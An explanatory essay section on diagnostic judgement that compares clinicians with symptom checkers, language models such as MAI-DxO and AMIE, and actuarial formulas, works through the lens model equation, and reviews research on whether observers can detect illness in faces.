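Symptom checkers are websites and apps that ask people about their complaints and suggest a cause or a course of action. Users answer the questions themselves, whereas a doctor filled in de Dombal's form. In 2015 Hannah Semigran and colleagues at Harvard tested 23 symptom checkers on 45 standard written cases. The checkers listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of attempts and in the top 20 in 58%. Their advice about urgency was suitable 57% of the time. That figure was 80% for emergencies and 33% for complaints that needed only self-care, so the typical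 error was to send people to a doctor unnecessarily.

Semigran's group then compared these results with those of physicians working from the same kind of written case. The physicians named the right diagnosis first in 72% of cases. They had not seen the patients either, so bedside cues cannot explain their lead. The symptom checkers made poor use of the information they had, and their mistakes probably did not come from being unable to see the patients, at least in these cases.

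### Language models on written cases

Large language models have removed most of that weakness. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 143 cases from the same journal series on which INTERNIST-1 had done poorly. The model listed the correct diagnosis among its possibilities in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On a separate set of 20 teaching cases, physicians graded written explanations of the reasoning on a ten-point scale. The model got full marks for 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians.

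One of their experiments tested the skill used in the Bayes example. Earlier researchers had asked 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test result, in five primary care cases. The clinicians' estimates were much more scattered than the model's. In a case of possible poor blood supply to the heart, the model's estimates after the test result were also substantially closer to the reference answer. A language model is probably more likely than a randomly chosen clinician to correctly revise a probability from 1% to 7.5%, rather than to 2% or 45%.

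However, the model did not include a significantly larger share than physicians did of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must rule out. M3 Global Research also summarises a 2026 *JAMA Network Open* paper by Rao and colleagues in which language models tended to settle on one diagnosis while several were still possible.

### Simulated patients that answer questions

A full written case makes diagnosis easier because its writer has already chosen the relevant facts. Microsoft built a harder test and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the panel's work.

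According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of very hard cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. Physicians without reference materials scored 22% on the hard cases, according to the Korean news report *Better Than Doctors* (Park, 2026). Park also cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams, not to generalists working alone. The generalists' score is therefore a low bar, but specialists or teams would have to beat it by 47 points to match MAI-DxO on the hard cases.

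Nori and colleagues described the method in their earlier preprint. The physician or program starts with a description of a patient in two or three sentences, such as a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil that antibiotics had not helped. The physician or program can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. The task begins much closer to Blois's point A than earlier tests did, and the result is good evidence that computers no longer do badly there, at least for patients who already have a written file.

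As in Cabot's seminars, the file contains only what clinicians looked for. If a real patient held her neck oddly, a doctor had to notice, suspect that it mattered, test the neck and record "neck stiffness". In the simulation, the program gets this finding by typing "Is her neck stiff?", and a program with enough medical knowledge can submit that question for every patient with a headache.

If the file doesn't contain the answer to a question, the Gatekeeper generates a fictional answer that fits the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues added this feature because the reply "Not Available" had given players a clue that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, real and invented, and flagged only eight as possible problems. So the invented answers were convincing, but they can't add any information about the actual patient. If a program requests a description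 of the woman with the sore throat, it might get a plausible one even though nobody recorded how she looked. Good questions can bring more of the file into X but can't recover anything from U.

In one of the preprint's examples, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model without the panel fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, and got the diagnosis right for $795. The reasoning was excellent, but the "patient" was a language model that had been given the answer and disclosed it when asked. Real patients may conceal such things, as Dworkin's patient with the cocaine did until he was frightened.

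Like the program, the physicians in the preprint could only type questions into a chat window, and they never saw or heard anyone. This makes the comparison a fair test of reasoning, but it also removes any advantage the physicians might have had from being in the room.

The preprint's cases also included no healthy patients or trivial complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Much of a GP's judgement is recognising that somebody is fine. The emergency cases in the later version are more ordinary, but Park describes them as hospital admissions, so they probably still leave out patients doctors sent home.

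### When people describe the symptoms themselves

Outside a simulation, patients often have to supply the facts themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten written cases. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

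When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

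Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find where the loss occurred. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, so about a quarter of the cases went wrong between the scenario and the model's reply. One reason was that users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

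An even larger loss occurred when the chatbots replied to participants. They offered about two possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. This half of the failure has to do mainly with how software communicates, rather than what it can detect.

The incomplete opening messages are more relevant to clinical judgement. Many participants left out important details even though they had a complete written account of the illness on the screen and nothing to be embarrassed about. Real patients have no such account, and doctors interview them partly because people don't know which of their symptoms are important. A system that relies on patients to describe their illness well will often get an incomplete description.

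The three models were already old when the study came out, and newer ones may ask better questions. The study's findings about simulated patients are less dated. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients, and these simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Simulated patients are therefore a poor substitute for people in the part of the process where information is lost.

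### Emergency records and real appointments

Two studies from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, are closer to clinical practice. In the first, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used the unedited records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at three stages of the visit. OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians each proposed diagnoses from the text. Two other physicians graded the answers and could hardly ever tell which came from the model. The table gives the share of cases in which o1 and each physician proposed the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

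| Stage of the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Testing on real records largely answers the complaint that language models only do well on polished cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues emphasise that the model's lead was most pronounced at triage, where there was the least information. That is true of recorded information, but triage may also be the stage at which the text leaves out most. The nurse could see whether the patient was breathing fast or slowly, and whether they were grey or pink. The two physicians in the study saw none of this, and nobody compared the model with the nurse.

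The researchers acknowledge that they tested only text, and they give the sound of a patient's distress as an example of what clinicians also use. They add that emergency decisions are often more about how urgent a case is and where the patient should go than about the exact diagnosis. A general impression of illness seems most useful for those decisions.

Google's AMIE, a chatbot that takes a medical history by text, has been through a longer series of tests. In the early ones, actors played the patients and AMIE outperformed primary care physicians, who also had to use text chat. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* extended the approach to 100 simulated cases with several visits each and found AMIE at least as good as 21 physicians at planning care.

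Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, then tested AMIE on real patients. One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A physician watched each conversation and could stop it, but none needed to. Eight weeks after the appointments, a panel established final diagnoses from the charts of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%.

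Some of that agreement may be due to AMIE's influence on the clinicians. The clinician who saw the patient had usually read AMIE's list before the appointment, and this may have affected what went into the chart. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final answer was a clinician's opinion. Accuracy was somewhat lower, but still high, among the 46 patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a test.

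In this comparison, unlike the others, the doctors saw most patients, in person or by video. They could also examine those who came in, and they had the medical record. AMIE had only the chat, with no examination, tone of voice or record. Graders who did not know which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They preferred the doctors' plans for practicality and cost. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues suggest that AMIE kept a longer list of possible diagnoses because it had less information about the patient, and that this led to more investigation than necessary.

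AMIE outperformed doctors in the simulations but only tied with them once they could work normally. The study can't show why, because several things changed at once. The doctors could see and hear the patients, they had the patient's record and AMIE's own notes, and the complaints were real rather than acted.

It also tested AMIE on patients for whom appearance was unlikely to matter much. Clinic staff had already decided that nobody needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. Two people got past these exclusions because the reason on their chart was not what they really wanted to discuss. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, and text chat was enough to bring out both. These are only two cases, but they resemble that of Chida's patient, which makes them more relevant here than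 any percentage.

Larger studies are under way. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with the American provider Included Health, and Microsoft has begun testing MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel. Google has also moved on to video because it now considers text "a fundamental constraint" (Google Research, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*).

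### Reasoning and noticing

In the MAI-DxO and emergency-record comparisons, doctors and software worked from the same kind of text, so neither had U. The software did better, which means that it estimates P(Y | X) better than those doctors do. Its lead is now large enough that "computers can't reason like a clinician" is a poor objection to decision-support systems. In the Bayes example, estimating well means getting 7.5% rather than 2% from the three symptoms. Raising the estimate to 45% depends on somebody seeing that the patient looks ill, which can't be worked out from those symptoms.

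These tests also don't show that doctors are good at noticing what the reported symptoms leave out. A doctor's impression could have a likelihood ratio of 10, or it could feel convincing but have a ratio of 1, which would make it uninformative. Only the AMIE clinic let doctors use their impressions, and the tie between AMIE and the doctors there has at least two explanations. Looking at patients may add little when their complaints are mild, or it may add a good deal, and AMIE made up for the lack of it by reasoning better.

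A simple change to the design could help tell these apart. Before examining the patient, the clinician would write down how ill the patient seemed, on a scale of one to ten, and the researchers would run the model with and without that number. If the number improved the model's predictions, the impression contained information that was missing from the chat.

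## Comparisons of clinicians with formulas given the same facts

Formulas beat clinicians at drawing conclusions from a file long before language models did. Psychologists and sociologists have run such comparisons for about a century, mostly with formulas that a clerk could work out by hand. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) identifies a 1928 study as the earliest known. In it, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois and counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime, were in each person's favour. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

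Paul Meehl turned this into a general question in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A clinician and a formula each predict the same outcome for the same people, and a researcher checks both predictions against what happened. The formula should be fitted to earlier cases, because one fitted to the people it is predicting will look more accurate than it is. Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict he was, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate. Meehl cautioned that some researchers hadn't tried their formulas on fresh cases, and that most reports said little about how good the clinicians were. Nearly all the studies were also about predicting success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major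 psychosis.

In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl published a review in *Science* called *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* ("actuarial" here means "by formula"). They reviewed the nearly 100 studies done by then and found the same pattern in almost all of them.

William Grove and colleagues then did a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 136 studies that predicted something about health or human behaviour. In their 1996 summary, Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed no clear difference and 8 favoured the clinician. The full paper, published in 2000, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, formulas were well ahead in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

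Formulas are rarely less accurate than clinicians, but often they are only about as accurate. Grove and Meehl think the formula should be preferred in those cases because it is cheaper. That makes sense when the alternative is paying a psychologist to read files, but less when a doctor has to examine the patient anyway. Grove and Meehl also looked for a type of problem or clinician common to the eight studies in which clinicians did better, and found none. Their best explanation is a combination of chance and the extra information that clinicians often had.

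### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. A formula based on facts such as age and introversion gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick to 90%. The formula could hardly have allowed for the injury, because broken legs are too rare to show up in data on cinema-going.

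Anyone can confirm that a leg is broken, and everybody knows that a broken leg will keep someone from going out for the evening. A grey face or an odd silence may give a clinician the feeling that a patient "isn't right". That feeling might be just as informative as a broken leg, but nobody can know that until they have checked how often such feelings are correct.

It is also hard to improve on a formula by overruling it. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly 83% of the time. Overruling it makes its wrong answers right and its right answers wrong, so this helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician picks, although it is wrong in only 17% of cases overall. A clinician who overruled it in a random fifth of cases would lower accuracy to about 70%.

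Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a study of progressive brain dysfunction in which a formula identified 83% of cases correctly. Given the same test results, experienced clinicians identified 58% correctly and inexperienced ones 63%. When other clinicians also saw the formula's answer, the experienced ones reached 75% and the inexperienced ones 68%, so both groups would have done better by copying the formula.

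Meehl's book contains a similar result. Melton had 14 counsellors predict the first-year grades of 543 college students. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, although the difference was of borderline significance. The formula did help the weak counsellors, who became as accurate as the good ones when they could use it.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl conclude that clinicians see too many exceptions to formulas. They also suggest that clinicians might beat the formulas if they overruled them more sparingly, but thought nobody had tested this properly. The comparison studies mostly count every error as equally bad. A ward doctor who distrusts ten reassuring scores and is right about one patient has made nine errors, but may still have done the right thing if that patient would otherwise have died.

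### Models of the clinician

In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked whether a formula could improve on clinicians even when nobody knew the outcomes. He used judgements that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who had used the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Each result was a profile of 11 scores. Meehl had chosen this task because psychologists believed the meaning lay in the pattern of the scores, so merely adding them up ought to work badly.

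For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. This sum was a model of the psychologist rather than the illness, because he fitted it without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the models' results with the diagnoses. The figures below are correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

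| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Typical model of one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

In 86% of cases, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time.

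The model can predict better than the psychologist whose judgements it was built from because it consistently gives each fact the weight the psychologist usually gives it. Tiredness, boredom and distraction lead people to judge the same profile differently on different days, and this random variation can only make predictions worse. The model also leaves out any valid insight that doesn't fit a weighted sum, but for most of these psychologists, losing that insight did less harm than the inconsistency.

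The average rating of all 29 psychologists supports this explanation. Averaging cancelled out much of their individual inconsistency, so a model had less to remove, and it did slightly worse than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35). The gap is tiny, but it would be expected if the psychologists shared some valid judgement that a weighted sum could not reproduce.

None of these correlations is high, and a formula fitted to the diagnoses was more accurate than every psychologist and every model. Goldberg recommended modelling clinicians only where there are no reliable outcomes to fit a formula to.

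### The lens model equation

Goldberg's explanation can be made exact with an equation from the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes the model as symmetrical, with the environment on one side and the person judging it on the other. The cues are the lens in between. The same cues can be used to predict both the outcome and the person's judgement, and the equation compares the two predictions:

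r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the clinician's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- Re is how predictable the outcome is, measured by the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the recorded cues.
- Rs is how predictable the clinician is, measured by the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum of the same cues that best reproduces them. Researchers usually call this consistency.
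- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 if the clinician weights the cues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained, in the outcomes on one side and in the judgements on the other.

For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. With these values, the equation gives an accuracy of about 0.29, which matches the observed 0.28 apart from rounding and averaging.

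C matters most for the question of unrecorded information, because it measures valid judgement that the linear model misses. Two patients with the same age, pulse and temperature get the same score from any weighted sum of those cues, but a clinician may think one of them looks worse. If the patients who look worse to the clinician also tend to do worse, C is positive.

A positive C can have two sources, however. The clinician may have noticed something that wasn't recorded, such as pallor, or may be using the recorded inputs in a way that a weighted sum can't express, for instance by worrying about a fast pulse only in patients without a fever. A more flexible model of the same inputs could learn the second but not the first. Separating them properly requires a conditional-independence test, which checks whether the judgement still helps predict the outcome once all the recorded inputs are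 known.

Now suppose a clinician weights the cues perfectly, so G = 1, with Re = 0.7 and Rs = 0.8.

- If C = 0, the clinician's accuracy is 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- If C = 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.13, and the clinician's accuracy is 0.69.
- The model of the clinician has perfect consistency and nothing left over, so its accuracy is G × Re = 0.70 in both cases.
- With C = 0.3, the best combination of the model and the clinician has an accuracy of √(0.7² + (0.3 × 0.71)²), or about 0.73.

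The clinician with C = 0.3 does slightly worse than the model, so a study that only counted winners would favour the formula. But this clinician has useful information that the model lacks, and combining the two works better than using either alone. The clinician would need a C of at least 0.33 to beat the model unaided.

With the same numbers on a common scale, the clinician's judgement gives a weight of 0.8 to the weighted sum and 0.6 to everything else, while the best combination gives them 0.7 and 0.21. Everything else contains real information but also a lot of noise, and the clinician gives it about two and a half times the weight it deserves relative to the weighted sum. Clinicians make much the same mistake when they see too many "broken legs", or exceptional facts that seem to justify overriding the formula.

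The size of C depends on the task. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers, many of them laboratory experiments with no medical content. Average accuracy was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for models of those people. C averaged 0.05, but it was 0.03 when researchers gave people the cue values and 0.13 when people had to work out the values, and often find the cues, themselves. It was also higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth think that people who found their own cues used information the researchers had left out.

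This is some of the best evidence that experts looking at the real thing notice more than researchers record. It is indirect, because it compares different studies of different tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth also entered C as zero for the many experimental papers that didn't report it, which may exaggerate the contrast. The models were more accurate on average in every category they examined, including those where C was highest.

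C is also not very sensitive to rare but decisive facts, because a correlation depends on all the cases together. If a nurse correctly disagreed with the score about one collapsing patient in a thousand and agreed with it about the rest, C would barely change.

### Clinicians who met the person

A comparison in which the clinician and the formula receive the same file leaves out U, as do the tests of language models on written cases, so it can't show on its own that bedside judgement is useless.

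In most of the studies Grove and Meehl accepted, though, the clinician had more information than the formula, and the formula never had more. The extra information was often just more written records, but in some studies the clinician had also met the person.

In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared how well a formula and counsellors predicted the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. The formula used the student's high school rank and an aptitude score. The counsellors had both of these, several more test results, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. For women, predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the formula. For men, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.45. Meehl, in his book, called the two methods equally good, while Grove and Meehl later counted the difference for men as significant. On either reading,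 the extra information gave the counsellors no advantage over the formula.

Melton's 14 counsellors also made their predictions straight after talking to each student for 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a formula that used two numbers. The other three were more accurate, but not significantly so.

A 1941 study by Wittman is closer to medicine. Psychiatric staff predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and Wittman made separate predictions using a scale that added up 30 ratings from each patient's history and psychiatric examination. Across the 343 patients, the scale's predictions were right about 81% of the time and the staff's about 45%. The comparison may have favoured the staff, because staff also judged, in a meeting, how well the treatment had worked.

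The 2000 meta-analysis is consistent with this, since clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview. One plausible reason is that interviews supply many vivid details that people find hard to ignore, even though most are irrelevant to the outcome.

Grove and Meehl argue that extra information can only help the clinician, so a clinician who has it and still loses to the formula has no excuse. Their argument holds for deciding whether the clinician or the formula should make the prediction. It doesn't show that the extra information was worthless, because the clinician in the worked example also had extra information and lost by 0.01. Finding out whether the information had value would take the same comparison as for AMIE, here between the formula with and without the counsellor's impression. Melton came closest, but gave the formula's prediction to the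 counsellors instead of adding their impressions to the formula.

These results are also hard to apply to a hospital ward. A student's grades next spring depend on months of events that no counsellor can see in an interview. Whether a patient is about to collapse depends largely on the current state of their body, some of which may be visible. The interview studies are therefore good evidence against trusting one's impression of a person's future, but weak evidence about a nurse's impression that somebody looks ill. Comparisons of emergency physicians with sepsis scores are more relevant, because the physician is judging the condition of a patient they can see.

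Several of these studies also suggest that clinicians notice more than they manage to use. All the patient information in Wittman's formula came from staff, and some of its 30 ratings were highly subjective. In another study in Meehl's book, skilled judges read first interviews with clients and rated several fairly complex factors. A crude formula that combined these ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a new sample, but the judges' own overall predictions were no better than chance. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn found something similar among pathologists who examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long patients lived, but a formula based on their ratings of individual features did predict survival.

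De Dombal's abdominal pain program also combined findings that doctors had entered, and it diagnosed more accurately than senior doctors. These results undermine the idea that only a clinician can combine such observations, though a clinician still had to make the observations.

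## Studies of what illness does to a face and whether people can see it

Wittman's scale and de Dombal's program were both limited by how accurately staff observed patients. Faces are a convenient way to test that accuracy, because researchers can photograph someone once and show the picture to hundreds of observers.

### Volunteers made ill on purpose

John Axelsson of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm and colleagues published the central experiment in 2018. They injected 16 healthy volunteers with endotoxin, a substance from the outer wall of *E. coli* bacteria. Endotoxin can't infect anyone, but the immune system reacts to it as if it were an infection, and people feel tired and headachy for a while. On another occasion the same volunteers got a placebo injection of salt water, and they didn't know which injection was which. About two hours after each injection, the researchers photographed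 them in a white T-shirt, without make-up and with a neutral expression.

Sixty-two untrained people then looked at each photograph for five seconds and said whether the person was sick or healthy. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Could AI One Day Detect the Flu…Before You Even Feel Sick?*, they recognised 52% of the sick faces and 70% of the healthy ones. This means they called 52% of the sick faces sick but only 30% of the healthy ones, whereas someone guessing would call both sick equally often. The magazine describes the 52% as hardly better than chance, but it doesn't take the result for healthy faces into account.

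Psychologists combine the two percentages in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). The idea is that each face gives the rater an impression of illness, which can be weak or strong. The impressions from sick and healthy faces form two overlapping bell curves, and the rater says "sick" whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off. d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

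d′ = z(share of sick faces called sick) − z(share of healthy faces called sick)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Here z(0.52) is 0.05 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is 0.57. Tognetti, Thunell and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminating between sick and healthy faces based on early sickness cues*, calculate the same value from Axelsson's percentages. Axelsson's group reported 0.405, which is 0.57 divided by √2. Some versions of the formula include that division, so the two figures probably describe the same performance. On the undivided scale, 0 means that the rater can't tell the faces apart, and the GP in the invented cancer example would score about 1.5.

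The bell curves also imply an AUC of 0.66 for these raters, using the formula Φ(d′/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. The published AUC was 0.62, close to the 0.61 average of 52% and 70%, which is the AUC for yes-or-no answers. The lower figure makes sense because a yes or no discards any difference between a face that looks slightly ill and one that looks terrible.

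The likelihood ratio of a "sick" verdict is 52/30, or about 1.7. The Bayes example used an invented ratio of 10 for looking ill, which raised a patient's probability of disease from 7.5% to 45%. A ratio of 1.7 would raise it to 12%. The Sun Journal reports that the raters said "sick" 1,215 times and were right nearly 800 times, or about two times in three. They were right that often partly because half the photographs showed a sick person. In a waiting room where one person in 20 was ill in this way, a "sick" verdict from the same raters would be right about one time in 12.

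Medical Xpress' *That's sick! Humans identify infected peers from a photo* (2018) reports that 13 of 16 volunteers were correctly judged sick, and that some had barely felt ill when they were photographed.

A second group of raters scored the same photographs for particular cues. They rated the sick faces as more tired, with paler lips, redder eyes, droopier eyelids and mouth corners, and skin that was paler, duller, patchier and more swollen.

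Because each volunteer appears both sick and well, differences in age, bone structure or natural complexion cancel out, leaving the injection as the only plausible explanation for any change in appearance. The design is limited because the illness was mild and artificial, and the volunteers were young and healthy. They were also photographed early in the illness. *Human sickness detection is not dependent on cultural experience* (Arshamian, Sundelin and colleagues, 2021), which used photographs of 13 volunteers from this line of work, reports that temperature and heart rate peaked around four hours after the injection, two hours after the photographs were taken.

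Axelsson told Smithsonian magazine that he would expect people to do "a lot better" in person, where they could also use movement and smell. Tognetti and colleagues cite experiments that offer some support for this. People detected the same kind of sickness from body odour or from the way someone walked, and did better with sight and smell together than with either alone. The figure of 0.62 therefore seems to underestimate what people can perceive, by an unknown amount.

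### What changes, and who notices

Two follow-up studies looked at what the raters had been responding to. In 2017 Audrey Henderson and colleagues measured skin colour after an endotoxin injection and found that faces became lighter and less red. Tognetti and colleagues note that the change was measurable within an hour. This is direct evidence against the no-instrument claim for at least one cue, since a device can record pallor.

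In a 2019 study by Sarolidou and colleagues, raters thought sick volunteers looked sadder and more disgusted, and less happy and surprised, than healthy ones, though the volunteers were trying to look neutral. An observer who senses that something is wrong with a patient might therefore easily mistake illness for unhappiness, or the reverse.

Tognetti's own experiment was much larger, with 683 online raters. To protect the volunteers' privacy, the researchers blended the faces in pairs and showed ten sick and ten healthy composites. Raters got 60.3% right, with a d′ of 0.56, almost exactly the d′ that Axelsson's percentages give. This is convincing evidence that the finding holds for other raters, but it adds little about illness because the composites were made from the original set of photographs.

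Women were slightly more accurate than men (61% correct against 59%) and also faster. To test whether colour blindness, which is far more common in men, could explain the gap, Tognetti and colleagues simulated it by replacing the answers of 26 women with random ones. The women still did better. The comparison was exploratory, and a gap of two percentage points is too small to help in choosing who should look at a patient.

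Raters who said they were easily disgusted by body odours had a lower cut-off for calling a face sick, but they were no better at telling sick from healthy. Clinicians may differ in the same way. If two nurses see the same things, the one who raises the alarm more readily will catch more deteriorating patients but also raise more false alarms. Counting only the patients she catches would therefore overstate how perceptive she is.

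Some people do seem to be better at telling sick faces from healthy ones, however. Arshamian and colleagues describe work by Kurvers and Wolf, who found more variation between raters than expected, and a substantial number of very good ones. Kurvers and Wolf also simulated groups, and found that following the best member improved both sensitivity and specificity, but following the majority improved only specificity. If three raters judge independently and each correctly identifies 70% of healthy faces, the majority will identify 78% of them. If each recognises 52% of sick faces, the majority will recognise only 53%. A ward team that votes on whether a patient looks ill would mostly become better at recognising patients who are well.

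### Raters from elsewhere, and real infections

Arshamian and colleagues showed the Swedish faces to people in six communities: residents of Stockholm, Mexico City and Ubon in Thailand, and three groups with a hunter-gatherer tradition, the Maniq and Jahai of the Malay Peninsula and the Seri of north-western Mexico. All six groups did better than chance, both with single photographs and when choosing the sicker of two pictures of one person. The Swedes had no consistent advantage, and the Thai raters had nominally the best scores. The Maniq did worse than the Swedes, but there were only 18 of them. Seri and Mexican participants mentioned drooping eyelids as a helpful sign, and these were also among the most reliable cues for Swedish raters.

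This makes it unlikely that people learn the skill only from faces like those around them. The experiment couldn't show whether illness is equally visible in every face, because the people photographed were 13 white-looking Swedes.

Leung, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Training Improves Avoidance of Natural Sick Faces*, used ordinary infections, including flu, COVID-19 and strep throat, instead of the endotoxin. The 16 people photographed were between 8 and 79 years old and of several races. Each pair of photographs showed the same person sick and well, and 133 students at the University of Miami correctly picked the sick one about 70% of the time.

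Choosing between sick and healthy photographs of the same person is the closest any of these experiments comes to the situation of a GP who knows a patient's usual colour. Raters chose correctly 70% of the time. Percent correct in this kind of task is equivalent to an AUC, and a rater with Axelsson's d′ of 0.57 would be expected to score 66% when comparing two strangers. The illnesses and photographs were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that seeing the same person's healthy face helps only a little.

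Half of the students first spent about eight minutes learning to look for drooping eyes and slack facial muscles, and practising with feedback. When asked how they had decided, 92% of the trained students mentioned the eyes, compared with 66% of the others, and they mentioned the mouth about twice as often. Yet they recognised no more sick faces than the untrained students did (70% against 71%). The training did help on a second task, in which students chose whom to sit beside at dinner. Trained students avoided the sick twin in 70% of pairs afterwards, up from 65%, while the control group stayed at 65%.

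So the students could learn to state the cues without getting better at recognising illness from them. This fits Polanyi's view that a skill and the ability to explain it can exist separately, but the support is weak because the training was very short and nobody tested explicit recognition beforehand. The dinner result is also uncertain, because the difference in improvement between the groups was only marginally significant.

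### Patients in hospital

Faces of real patients are harder to study, and few studies exist. Cramer, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of facial cues for acute illness*, screened 8,377 records and included 13 studies. Many of the papers they rejected had recorded clinicians' overall impressions without specifying the basis for them. The 13 studies reported 35 different cues. Parted lips and a drooping mouth appeared in three studies each, and closed eyes, pale lips and pale skin in two each. Most of the rest appeared in only one, and no one had checked them in a new group of patients.

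Even this overstates how much independent evidence comes from wards. Four of the 13 studies used endotoxin-induced illness rather than patients. Three of those came from overlapping research teams and had 22 volunteers each, so they probably show the same faces. The fourth tested a neural network. The remaining nine had outcomes ranging from heart damage to unplanned admission to intensive care, which is why Cramer and colleagues did not pool the results.

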